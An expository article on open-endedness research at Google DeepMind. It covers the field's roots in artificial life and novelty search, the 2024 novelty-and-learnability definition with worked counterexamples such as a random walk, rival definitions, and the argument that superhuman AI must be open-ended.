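# Open-endedness research at Google DeepMind as a stated route to artificial superintelligence

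## What open-endedness research is and how it reached Google DeepMind

Open-endedness research studies systems that keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed end point, as biological evolution and human technology have done. In June 2024 eight researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, argued in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) that any artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI) must be open-ended. They defined ASI as an AI that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, and argued that the ingredients for building open-ended AI already existed. If they are right, training ever larger models on ever more human data will not be enough, and superintelligence will require systems that find their own problems and learn from their own results. Such systems are unpredictable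 by design, so the claim matters for safety as much as for engineering. It also bears on Google DeepMind's current work. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, head of Google DeepMind since August 2026, credits recent gains in Gemini, Google's family of models, to AI that helps to build its successors. Kavukcuoglu was speaking for the company, whereas the 2024 position paper gives the views of its eight authors.

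### Terms from machine learning

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers gradually to improve the model's performance on a measurable task. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated room, and receives a reward, a number that the designer has tied to success. The agent's policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that determines its next action from what it observes. Training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward. The agent must balance exploitation, repeating actions that already bring reward, with exploration, trying other actions to find out whether they bring more.

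AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, is the standard example of how far this can go. It improved largely by playing against itself, and it found winning moves that professionals would rarely have considered. But its policy is useful only for Go. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023), a doctoral thesis at University College London (UCL), describes the general problem. Agents easily overfit, which means that they master the environments they practise in but fail in slightly different ones, and they stop learning once they have mastered the set. Randomising the environments has limited benefit, because a random draw is less likely to teach the agent anything as the space of possible environments grows. Jiang's remedy was a better curriculum, which is the order in which the learner receives training tasks. A curriculum is automatic if an algorithm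 chooses it.

Foundation models, such as Gemini or the models behind ChatGPT, come from a different tradition. Their developers train them on huge amounts of human text, images and other data, mostly by having them predict missing or upcoming pieces, and then adapt them to many uses. A world model specifically predicts how an environment changes in response to actions. Given a view of a corridor and the action "step forward", it produces the next view. An agent can then practise inside those predictions without anyone programming a simulator by hand.

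### Artificial life and novelty search

As Hughes and colleagues recount, the term "open-ended" became prominent through the study of biological evolution and through artificial life, which studies living processes by imitating them in software. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s, short programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for processor time. Parasites that Ray had not designed soon appeared and used other programs' copying code. Disappointingly, worlds like this tended to produce little that was new after an early burst, while life on Earth has kept evolving for billions of years.

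Much of the field's theory is an attempt to explain what the software worlds lacked. In 2014, Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution, which Hughes and colleagues summarise. Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce. New individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion. Individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with their world. The way the system represents an individual must not limit its complexity. None of these conditions sets a target. Biological evolution produced eyes and brains without a plan, and the lack of one may have helped.

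Stanley and Joel Lehman had already tested that suspicion in 2008 with a method they called novelty search. It is a variant of an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes randomly altered copies of them, and breeds from those that score best. They tested it on a simulated robot that a neural network steered through a maze. The ordinary way to score a robot is by how close it ends up to the goal. But their maze had a dead end near the goal, and the correct route at first led away from the goal. Under ordinary scoring, robots that drive into the dead end score well and reproduce, while the algorithm discards those that set off along the correct route because they score badly. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) quotes Lehman and Stanley's name for this, a deceptive objective, which misleads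 the search "by actively pointing the wrong way".

Novelty search drops the goal from the scoring altogether. A robot's score is the average distance between the place where it stopped and the nearest places where other robots, past and present, have stopped:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the robot's final position and $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are its $k$ nearest neighbours; the maze experiments in *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) used $k = 15$. The first few robots to reach the dead end score well. Once it is crowded, robots have to stop somewhere new to score. The population therefore spreads through the maze, and eventually a robot stops at the goal, although no robot was rewarded for approaching it.

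These methods can produce very different results. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) compared them on a series of increasingly difficult mazes. Over 100 runs in the most deceptive maze, neither random search nor the search that rewarded closeness to the goal ever found a solution. Novelty search succeeded in 48 runs, and a variant that rewards robots for ending up somewhere unexpected, given the trend of earlier generations, succeeded in 67.

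This is good evidence that rewarding progress can be worse than ignoring it, but it is easy to overgeneralize. The experimenters designed these mazes to mislead, and novelty search still failed in about half the runs. A maze also has a limited number of places to stop, so a method that keeps reaching new ones will eventually reach the goal. The space of all possible programs or pictures has no such limit, and a search for novelty alone could wander indefinitely among things that are new but worthless. Hughes and colleagues say the principal difficulty in the history of the field has been structuring a search so that it regularly finds things that are both new and interesting to people.

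### Stepping stones and AI-generating algorithms

Stanley and Lehman generalised the maze into an argument about discovery in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They argued that an ambitious goal usually lies many inventions away, and that these stepping stones seldom resemble the goal, so anyone who judges them by resemblance will discard the ones that matter. The better policy for a distant goal is to collect whatever is interesting and see where it leads. Their favourite illustration was Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the software bred variations of them. Stanley arrived at a picture of a car by way of an alien's face, whose eyes became the wheels. If he had selected for likeness to a car from the start, he would have had no reason to keep the face.

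*General Subpopulation Framework and Taming the Conflict Inside Populations* (2019) puts the argument in technical terms. As a problem grows in size and complexity, it becomes improbable that any scoring function can lead a search straight to the solution. The argument does not apply when the steps are already known, because one can then reward each step in turn, and planning works. The maze tested the case in which nobody knows the steps. In Picbreeder, people did the choosing, and their sense of what was interesting kept the collection from filling up with noise. An automatic version needs a substitute for their judgment.

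POET, a 2019 system that Stanley, Lehman and Jeff Clune built with colleagues at Uber, comes closest to demonstrating open-endedness automatically. It evolves obstacle courses and simulated walkers together, and occasionally moves a walker from one course to another. According to Hughes and colleagues, walkers learned to cross terrain that they could not master by training on it directly, because skills from one course turned out to be stepping stones for another. However, POET will stall once its walkers can cross every terrain that its designers' encoding can describe.

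In the same year, Clune observed that most AI researchers were looking for the building blocks of intelligence by hand, one at a time, and expected somebody to assemble them later. He proposed AI-generating algorithms instead. These would produce general AI through their own search, by learning the architecture of their neural networks, learning the algorithms that train them, and generating the environments in which they learn. He thought this could work because Darwinian evolution, a simple process, produced human minds. An obvious worry is the amount of computation required. Evolution took a few billion years across a whole planet, and nobody knows how much of that work a more efficient search could avoid.

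Foundation models changed the estimate because they were trained on an enormous record of what people write and make. They can propose sensible variations of a program or a text, where older methods made random ones, and can roughly judge which variations a person would find interesting. Hughes and colleagues use Clune's phrase for this, "standing on the shoulders of giant human datasets". The models offer at least a partial answer to the question that Picbreeder left open.

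*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, published in 2022 by Minqi Jiang, Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette, connects this history to mainstream machine learning. It argues that the field was moving from the problem of learning from data to the problem of choosing what data to learn from. In reinforcement learning, the second problem is called exploration, because an agent's actions determine what it sees next. The builders of a language model face it too, but they mostly settle it before training, when they decide what data to collect. The paper calls for one account of exploration that covers both cases. Hughes and colleagues cite it several times, and in their opening pages they make "learning what data to learn from" a requirement for any system with the open-endedness that ASI needs.

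### The team at DeepMind

DeepMind had an open-ended learning team before open-endedness became part of an argument about superintelligence. Max Jaderberg started the team, according to Towards Data Science's *100. Max Jaderberg*, the notes to a 2021 podcast interview. Its motive was the narrowness of game-playing agents. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, had to be retrained from scratch for every game (DeepMind, 2021). In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on hundreds of thousands of different games in XLand, a simulated 3D world, and then gave them games they had never seen, including Capture the Flag. The 2021 paper has no authors in common with the 2024 paper, which has eight.

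The core of the later group formed mostly outside DeepMind. Rocktäschel worked at Facebook's AI research laboratory (FAIR) in London and taught at UCL, where he supervised Jiang's thesis. Jack Parker-Holder, who did his doctorate at Oxford, was an intern at FAIR in 2021. Michael Dennis was a doctoral student of Stuart Russell's at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group in Berkeley. In 2021 and 2022 the three of them wrote papers with Jiang on generating training environments automatically, and in 2022 they ran the *Workshop on Agent Learning in Open-Endedness* together. OpenAI also had an open-endedness team, which Stanley had started, according to Brain Inspired's *BI 086 Ken Stanley*.

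Rocktäschel moved to DeepMind in May 2022 and became lead of its Open-Endedness team that month, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. Parker-Holder and Dennis joined him there. An undated DeepMind recruitment notice, *Research Scientist, Open-Endedness*, gives the team's aim as designing systems capable of "unbounded complexity, with the potential to surprise both our learning agents and human observers". It also states the belief that this will be critical to "solving intelligence", DeepMind's stated mission. The 2024 definition keeps the idea of surprising an observer and adds that the observer must be able to learn from what the system produces.

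Parker-Holder expressed a more cautious version of the hope in Imbue's *Jack Parker-Holder, DeepMind* (2022). He suggested that an open-ended process that starts with a simple problem and widens its range towards all possible problems might eventually produce something more general than the AI of the time. He saw whether to call it artificial general intelligence as a matter of degree. In May 2024, a month before the paper, Rocktäschel's *Open-Endedness and General Intelligence* (2024) described three strands of research: agents that set themselves problems, world models that give agents endless places to learn, and language models that improve themselves.

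The strands share many of the same people. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, by Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, presented AdA, the successor to the 2021 XLand agents, in January 2023. Four of the eight authors (Hughes, Parker-Holder, Rocktäschel and Feryal Behbahani) worked on it, along with several people from the first XLand paper. Experience with agents of this kind also led to Genie, the team's world model. Parker-Holder recalled in a16z speedrun's *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds* that in 2022 the available simulations were not rich or varied enough to train a general agent, so he and his colleagues decided to train a model that would generate them. All of the eight authors except Tom Schaul are on the first Genie paper. So is Clune, whose CV lists a post as senior research advisor at DeepMind from 2023 to 2025. Rocktäschel and Clune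 have since left to found their own company.

The main DeepMind works, in chronological order, are XLand (July 2021), AdA (January 2023), Promptbreeder (September 2023), FunSearch (December 2023), Genie (February 2024), SIMA (March 2024), the position paper on open-endedness and ASI (June 2024), Genie 2 (December 2024), AlphaEvolve (May 2025), Genie 3 (August 2025), SIMA 2 (November 2025) and Project Genie (January 2026).

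## The 2024 definition of an open-ended system

Researchers had long described an open-ended system as one that never stops producing interesting things, without settling what counts as interesting. Hughes and colleagues replaced "interesting" with a test of prediction. They define a system as open-ended, from an observer's perspective, if and only if the sequence of artifacts it produces is novel and learnable. Roughly, the observer must keep being surprised while getting better at predicting what comes next. These demands are compatible because they concern different comparisons.

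### The two conditions

A system $S$ produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3, \ldots$. An artifact can be any output, such as a design, a research paper, or a game-playing agent at some point in its training. An observer $O$ watches the artifacts arrive and cannot interfere. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, the observer has a statistical model $\hat{X}_t$ that predicts any later artifact $X_T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures the error of that prediction, with higher numbers for worse predictions. For example, $\ell(10,50)$ is the error in predicting the fiftieth artifact after seeing the first ten. Because chance may affect what the system produces, the definition uses the expected loss, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$, which is the average over many identical copies of the system.

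The system displays novelty if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T : \ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words, if the observer's knowledge is frozen at any point, then for every later artifact there is a still later one that the frozen observer predicts worse. The next artifact need not be more surprising than the last, and a system may repeat itself for a long time, as long as it eventually produces something less predictable than everything so far.

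The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t < t' < T : \ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Here the artifact to predict stays fixed, and each additional artifact the observer sees must, on average, improve the prediction.

In a table of expected losses with a row for each $t$ and a column for each $T$, novelty means that no row has a maximum, and learnability means that every column falls from top to bottom. The loss need not grow without limit. A loss of $1 - t/T$ satisfies both conditions although it never reaches 1, so a system whose surprises become steadily smaller can still qualify.

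Hughes and colleagues account for interestingness through the loss function, not as a separate term in the formulas. The interesting parts of an artifact are the features that the observer chooses to learn about. The observer must fix the loss in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore what the system produces, invent a novel and learnable sequence, and credit the system with it.

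### Television, research papers and Go

A television that shows random noise is the standard difficulty for any theory that rewards surprise, because every frame is different and none is worth watching. The noise fails the definition's novelty condition. The paper gives no numbers, but a simplified case shows why. Suppose each frame is a single random number with variance 1 around an average unknown to the observer, who always predicts the mean of the frames seen so far. After $t$ frames, the expected squared error for any later frame is $1 + 1/t$. This falls from 1.1 after ten frames to 1.05 after twenty, so the noise is learnable. But it is not novel, because an observer who has seen ten frames has the same expected error, 1.1, for the thousandth frame as for the eleventh.

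If somebody with a remote control periodically switches the television to a new, arbitrary pattern of noise, each change may bring novelty, but the earlier patterns don't help predict the next one. Watching for longer does not in general reduce the prediction error, so the system fails on learnability instead.

The 2024 paper's everyday example of an open-ended system is a research laboratory whose artifacts are its papers, observed by a student at another laboratory. The student finds the work novel if, whatever they know now, some later paper will surprise them more. Someone who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and present-day particle physics harder still. The work is learnable if reading the earlier papers helps the student predict the current one. The loss reflects which features matter to the observer, so the student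 will probably ignore a paper's font and study its method closely.

AlphaGo is the most important example for AI. Its artifacts are the successive policies produced in training. They are novel to expert players because they win with unusual moves. They are learnable because people who study AlphaGo's play get better results against it. Yet training keeps producing policies that beat even people who learned from the earlier ones. This reading of AlphaGo's history is plausible, but it is not a measurement. Learnability requires every additional policy to improve the prediction of every later one, and better results against AlphaGo are only indirect evidence of that.

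Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. An oracle that knew the perfect strategy for Go and predicted how often each policy would win against it would never find a policy novel. An average player would be surprised earlier in training than an expert, but would at some point stop learning because they could not work out how to use such unusual play. The paper also gives the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but could not learn from them. A student of aerospace engineering could do both, and an alien with vast knowledge of the subject would understand the designs without being surprised.

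Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers, because the research aims to make things that people value. They allow any observer in principle, so that the definition can cover systems more capable than people and biological evolution, which had no human observers for most of its history. A system can also observe itself, as when AlphaGo plays against its own policy and improves by learning from the games. They call a system's internal judge a proxy observer when the system uses that judge's feedback to improve itself.

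### Systems that run out of novelty

Because any real observer eventually stops watching, the definition has a time horizon $\tau$, and only artifacts before $\tau$ count. A system is finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some horizon, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them for every horizon. The finite version cannot be read strictly, because no artifact before the horizon can be more surprising than the most surprising one.

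The paper's example of finite open-endedness is AdA, a 2023 DeepMind agent that learned from an automatic curriculum of tasks in a simulated world. The artifacts are snapshots of the agent during training, and a human observer tries to predict which new abilities it will show. Its abilities widen in an order that people can follow, because of the curriculum. But the novelty begins to level off after about a month of training, because the tasks are not rich enough and the agent's network is too small. The paper predicts that AdA would almost certainly not remain open-ended with ten times as much computation.

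POET, which evolves obstacle courses and walkers together, runs into a similar limit because its encoding restricts the supply of courses. It creates new courses by altering old ones, ranks them by novelty, and keeps only the most novel, according to *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022). Hughes and colleagues attribute the courses' novelty to the randomness of the alterations, which makes new courses unpredictable, and their learnability to the small size of the alterations, which makes a course's ancestry a good guide to its features. Enhanced POET, the 2020 successor, uses an encoding that can represent a wider range of courses.

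Sometimes the observer reaches a limit before the system does. For example, a person reading ever more difficult Wikipedia articles in a sensible order will find that new articles keep surprising them and earlier ones help with later ones, until their memory is full and they begin to forget. If they forget what a derivative is, they will struggle with an article on the chain rule, so a longer reading history no longer helps and learnability fails. In a narrow field, the reader would run out of articles before their memory filled, and novelty would fail instead.

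Foundation models are the paper's main negative example. A model trained on a fixed dataset can only reproduce what an observer could also learn from that dataset, and once the observer has learned it, the model resembles the noisy television. The model may still look open-ended to a person if it covers more topics than the person can remember. Hughes and colleagues expect the limit to show on narrower tasks, as it did in studies of planning. They qualify this by noting that developers periodically retrain models on new data, including data from the models' own interactions with people and the world, and that a model's output also depends on the text in its context. A model that recombines ideas in its context, with some external check on the results, could in principle be open-ended, so the paper's conclusion applies to a model by itself and not to every system built around one.

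### A random walk passes the test

The definition handles the televisions well, but a different kind of noise gets through. The following calculation is not in the paper. A walker on a line tosses a coin at each turn and steps one unit left or right. The artifact is the walker's position after each toss, and the loss is the squared error. Since both directions are equally likely, the best prediction of any later position is the present one. Each toss still to come adds 1 to the expected squared error, so

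$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] = T - t.$$

| Positions seen | Error for the 12th | Error for the 13th | Error for the 14th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The error increases along each row, because $\ell(10,13) = 3$ is more than $\ell(10,12) = 2$, so the walk is novel. It decreases down each column, because $\ell(11,12) = 1$ is less than $\ell(10,12) = 2$, so the walk is also learnable. The same holds for every $t$ and $T$, which makes the random walk infinitely open-ended for this observer. Few people would call it interesting, because the observer learns only where the walker is.

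Hughes and colleagues would probably answer that the observer's choice of loss determines what counts as interesting. If the observer cares about the steps rather than the position, each step is an independent coin toss, the expected squared error is always 1, and both conditions fail. This is a reasonable answer, but the observer has to choose the loss before knowing anything about the system, so they can't switch to steps after discovering that it is a random walk. Squared error on the artifact itself is also a very ordinary choice.

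An appendix to the paper suggests a better fix, though for a different purpose. It distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which an observer can reduce by learning, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is pure chance, and claims that taking the expectation removes the effect of chance. This works for the noisy television because chance adds the same amount to the error on every frame. In the random walk, the error due to chance grows with distance, and averaging preserves that growth. Because real observers can only estimate the expectation, the appendix proposes subtracting an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty from the loss. For the random walk, this would leave an error of zero everywhere, so the walk would no longer count as novel.

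The difficulty extends beyond coin tosses. POET is said to be learnable because small alterations make the past a good guide to the present, but the same is true of the walk. POET differs from an aimless drift through possible obstacle courses because it has a rule for choosing which courses to keep, and the definition's two conditions do not include selection.

Neither of the paper's alternative formulations settles the matter. One of them uses compression. The observer encodes each artifact as a string of binary digits, using whatever patterns it found in the history $h_t$, and $|C_{h_t}(X_T)|$ is the length of the code. The system is novel if, for any fixed history, some later artifact always needs a longer code. It is learnable if a longer history always shortens the code for a given artifact:

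$$|C_{h_{t'}}(X_T)| < |C_{h_t}(X_T)| \quad \text{for } t < t' < T.$$

The paper conjectures that this definition is equivalent to the main one under suitable conditions, but does not prove it. The definition does capture a point from the Wikipedia example, that people can go on learning only because they compress what they know. The random walk also meets this definition. Specifying its position takes 1 bit on average for one toss ahead, 1.5 bits for two tosses and about 1.8 for three.

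The paper also allows the code to lose detail, as a compressed photograph does. One can then plot the number of bits an observer needs against the permitted level of error. In a "broadly" open-ended system, these curves rise for later artifacts and fall as the observer's history lengthens. The definition leaves open whether this should hold at every level of error or only on average.

The other formulation relaxes learnability, which in its strict form does not permit a single exception. It requires only that a longer history should seldom make the prediction worse:

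$$\mathbb{P}\big(\ell(t',T) \geq \ell(t,T)\big) < \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small probability. Hughes and colleagues call this weaker and more practical, but it judges individual outcomes where the original judges averages, so it can also be stricter. After ten tosses, the observer predicts that the walker will be in the same place at the twelfth. Half the time this is exactly right, and half the time the walker is two units away, for a squared error of 4. After eleven tosses the error is always 1. The extra observation therefore makes the prediction worse in half of all cases, and the walk fails for any reasonable $\delta$. The noisy television would fail too, along with many systems whose individual outputs depend heavily on chance, including some that people would find interesting.

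### Rival definitions

Most earlier accounts treated open-endedness as a property of the system itself, whereas Hughes and colleagues treat it as a relation between system and observer. *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) gives four necessary conditions on how a world works, which a designer can check without an observer having to predict anything. A random walk fails the first condition because nothing in it has to meet a minimal criterion to reproduce.

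Soros and Stanley also ran a controlled experiment on one of the conditions, that new individuals must create new ways of meeting the criterion, in a simulated world called Chromaria. Its creatures are coloured shapes that set out from the centre to find a spot whose colours match their own. Those that succeed plant themselves there and may reproduce. Their bodies remain and add new colours to the world, so each creature can open up places for later ones. In the control version, the creatures could not sense each other, which removed those opportunities. Soros and Stanley ran each version five times in each of two worlds, for 50,000 reproductions per run. In one world, the average variance of the creatures' paths was 1,273 in the standard version and 380 in the control. In the other, it was 1,579 and 625. This is good evidence that the condition matters in Chromaria, but it does not show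 that the condition is necessary everywhere. The experiment did not test the other three conditions.

Hughes and colleagues describe learnability as a generalisation of the minimal criterion, and novelty as the counterpart of the requirements for new opportunities and unlimited complexity. The first comparison is less convincing, because a minimal criterion stops a population from becoming trivial whether or not an observer could learn anything from the result.

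Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) had already defined open-endedness relative to an observer in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. They counted more than 200 machine-learning papers that used the term "open-ended learning" in 2022 and found that very few defined it. Those definitions tended to combine many properties, such as autonomy, intrinsic motivation and the ability to form abstractions. Sigaud and colleagues kept only one property, calling a process open-ended if, however long it has been running, it will later produce something that the observer considers new. The 2024 definition specifies "new" as unpredictable under a model learned from the history so far, and also requires learnability, to exclude white noise. The random walk also satisfies the 2023 version if "new" means a position that the walker has not reached before, since a coin-tossing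 walker eventually passes every previous record.

Another tradition defines open-endedness by whether a system changes its own rules. *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of novelty. As *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) explains them, variation is a new instance within an existing model of the system, innovation changes the model, and transformation changes the terms in which one can state a model. In chess, a new game would be variation and a new rule for the knight would be innovation. Only innovation and transformation count towards open-endedness. On this view AlphaGo looks much less impressive, because all its policies are ways of playing one unchanging game. *A Matter of Time* (2026) uses a related test, syntactic open-endedness, which a system passes if its novelty keeps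 exceeding what a fixed finite description could generate.

The most direct challenge comes from Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. They object that an agent could go on producing novel and learnable policies without finding out anything that helps it to do better. Their alternative applies to bandits, simplified reinforcement-learning problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, while the environment stays the same. For each level of expected reward $\rho$, they define its bit-equivalent:

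$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar{r}_\theta(A)] \geq \rho} \mathbb{I}(\theta; A).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, $\bar{r}_\theta(A)$ is the average reward for action $A$, and $\mathbb{I}(\theta;A)$ is the information the choice of action carries about those facts. So $B_\rho$ is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn an average reward of $\rho$. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over time, grows in proportion to time.

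Most textbook bandits fail this test. With ten possible actions, reaching any reward level takes at most about 3.3 bits of information, which is enough to name one action out of ten. Zhu and Van Roy construct a bandit that passes and call it the insatiable linear bandit. It works like an infinite row of switches, each of which changes the reward by a hidden amount when it is on. The amounts average −1, and only about one switch in six increases the reward. An agent that considers all the switches at once turns on far too many, and one that only ever considers the first hundred stops learning. The agent that succeeds starts by studying a few switches and gradually adds more.

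This account rules out the random walk, which has no performance to improve, by bringing back a fixed reward. Novelty search had abandoned such rewards because they can mislead. The account does not yet cover environments that change, and the designer has to set how quickly the agent widens its attention. It precisely describes open-ended improvement at a given task, which is narrower than what evolution or human culture does.

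### Can anyone measure it?

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham, who work on artificial life, think it is a mistake to try to quantify open-endedness. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) gives their reason, which is that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any measure defined beforehand. They would rather study the mechanisms that produce it, an approach that *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) also favours. They do still use measures in their own work. The *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stepney and Hickinbotham applied general measures to an arms race between simulated organisms and parasites, then devised specific ones for the innovations that appeared.

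The history of artificial life gives them some support. In 2014, Soros and Stanley noted that only one simulated world, Geb, had passed a well-known statistical test for unbounded evolution. Yet nobody had suggested that Geb, or any other artificial system, was as inventive as nature.

Hughes and colleagues explicitly disagree with Stepney and Hickinbotham. They argue that once the observer is fixed, open-endedness becomes an objective property that one can prove theorems about and test, for instance by checking how well people predict a system. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if their predictions come to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation and favours the simpler ones. A learning observer answers part of the objection, because it does not rely on a fixed model. But its loss function is fixed,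 so the measurement will miss any innovation in features that the loss ignores.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* names three practical ways to assess novelty and learnability, which are collecting human judgments, using language models as judges, and training a predictive model on the artifacts as they arrive. Most measures in use capture only part of the definition. *Enhanced POET* (2020) counts the environments that a system creates and later solves. An environment counts only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for every agent produced so far and some agent eventually masters it. This comes closer than most scores to capturing both novelty and learnability, although the judges are the system's own agents and not people.

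*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) cites the 2024 definition but uses only its novelty condition. It describes ASAL, which searches for simulations whose images keep changing, as judged by a vision-language model (one trained on pictures and text). The score depends on how closely each image resembles the most similar earlier one. The model stands in for a human observer, but ASAL does not test whether that observer learns, so a television that jumps between unrelated channels could score well. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a successor method improved on ASAL by 0.009 on a similar score, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The difference is probably real, but it is hard to know what it would mean to a person watching.

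*TerraLingua* (2026) shows why novelty alone can be a misleading sign of open-endedness. It simulates communities of language-model agents that create artifacts others can extend. The agents produced more novelty than in other settings when resources were abundant or when making an artifact carried a cost, but their artifacts were less complex, scoring 0.63 and 0.60 respectively. Artifacts in the "creative" setting, where agents more often built on existing work, scored 0.73. *TerraLingua* therefore looks for persistence, long lines of descent and rising complexity as well as novelty.

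Other papers have adopted the 2024 definition without trying to estimate its losses. *ROTATE* (2025) restates the two conditions and argues that its method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners meets them. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) also adopts the conditions, but applies the label "open-ended AI" to a continuum of systems that includes language models with memory and agents that modify themselves. Many of those systems might not meet the two conditions, at least over a long horizon.

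## The argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues use their definition to support the claim that any artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI) must be open-ended. Their argument has four steps:

1. An ASI does better than every human at a wide range of tasks.
2. These tasks include discovery, which is how people and societies accumulate knowledge and technology.
3. Discovery requires new evidence, and the discoverer has to keep adapting to what it has already found.
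4. Nobody can efficiently collect, in advance, a dataset that would supply this.

The steps about discovery support the conclusion that an ASI is open-ended, while the step about datasets supports a conclusion about how to build one. The first conclusion could be true even if the second is false. If somebody managed to train an ASI on a fixed dataset, it could still keep making discoveries once it was running, and it would then be open-ended although its training was not.

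Hughes and colleagues also claim only that open-endedness is necessary for ASI, not that it is sufficient. They cite 2023 research, which Dennis co-wrote, in which copies of AlphaZero lost to strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. They conclude that an open-ended system need not explore the whole of a problem.

### Superhuman performance without discovery

Much of the argument depends on Hughes and colleagues' assumption that the wide range of tasks an ASI can do includes discovery. A wide range of tasks need not include research. A system that translated, diagnosed illnesses, drove and wrote software better than anyone alive would arguably count as an ASI even if it never had an original idea. The assumption is still reasonable, because an AI that left science to people would disappoint most of those who want ASI.

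One could instead require an ASI to beat humans at everything they now do. Many of these tasks have a ceiling. A system whose diagnoses were always correct, for example, could not improve them, and an observer who had watched it for long enough would stop finding its work novel, just as an oracle with the perfect strategy for Go never finds a new policy novel. Research is different because a system that outdoes the best physicist has to find things that no physicist has found. Business is different too because rivals respond to whatever worked last time. Whether a system could beat humans at all existing tasks without being open-ended therefore depends on whether those tasks include activities like research and business.

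Even if an ASI must do research, its novelty need not be endless. A system that made more discoveries in a few decades than any physicist makes in a career, and then ran out, would still have outperformed every human. In the 2024 paper's terms, it would be finitely open-ended. Humanity as a whole has kept making discoveries for much longer, partly because new people keep arriving with new ideas. The argument for endless novelty therefore works only if one compares an ASI with a civilisation rather than a person. Hughes and colleagues do not separate the two when they describe open-ended invention as the way "human individuals and society at large" gain knowledge.

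Discovery also comes in different kinds. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, distinguish finding a solution with existing concepts from inventing a new concept, such as negative numbers or entropy, that changes which problems people can state. They offer a test for whether a new concept $\pi$ is worth having. Suppose a system describes its solutions in a language $\mathcal{L}$, and adding $\pi$ gives the language $\mathcal{L}'$. Let $L_{\mathcal{L}}(\pi)$ be the length of the concept's definition. Let $L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that the system can find with a search budget $B$, which is infinite if it finds none. Over a family of tasks $F$, the concept must save more than it costs:

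$$L_{\mathcal{L}}(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}'}(f) < \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f).$$

The new concept must also make some previously unsolvable tasks solvable. These conditions do not quite work together, because if even one task had no solution before, the right-hand side of the inequality is infinite. The inequality then holds whenever the new concept makes every task solvable, however long the solutions are. Counting the savings only on tasks that were already solvable would fix this.

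The distinction is still useful, because a system could be superhuman at searching with the concepts people gave it and never add one of its own. According to Cao and Yang, AI has made discoveries fastest in fields such as code and mathematics, where the concepts are fixed and checking is easy. They acknowledge that the program DreamCoder already turns recurring pieces of its solutions into reusable functions, though only in formal languages and with a test of success its designers supplied. They think the harder problem is knowing which new concepts to keep, since a concept's value may appear only in work it later makes possible. Stanley and Lehman make the same argument about stepping stones.

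### Data collected in advance

Hughes and colleagues doubt that a fixed dataset is enough, partly because developers may soon run out of high-quality text and images. They cite a 2022 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, claim that developers have already used most of the high-quality data or soon will. By high-quality they mean data that can still improve a strong agent, so the supply shrinks as agents get better, even if people keep writing. They also describe progress from human data alone as "demonstrably slowing", but they give no measurement.

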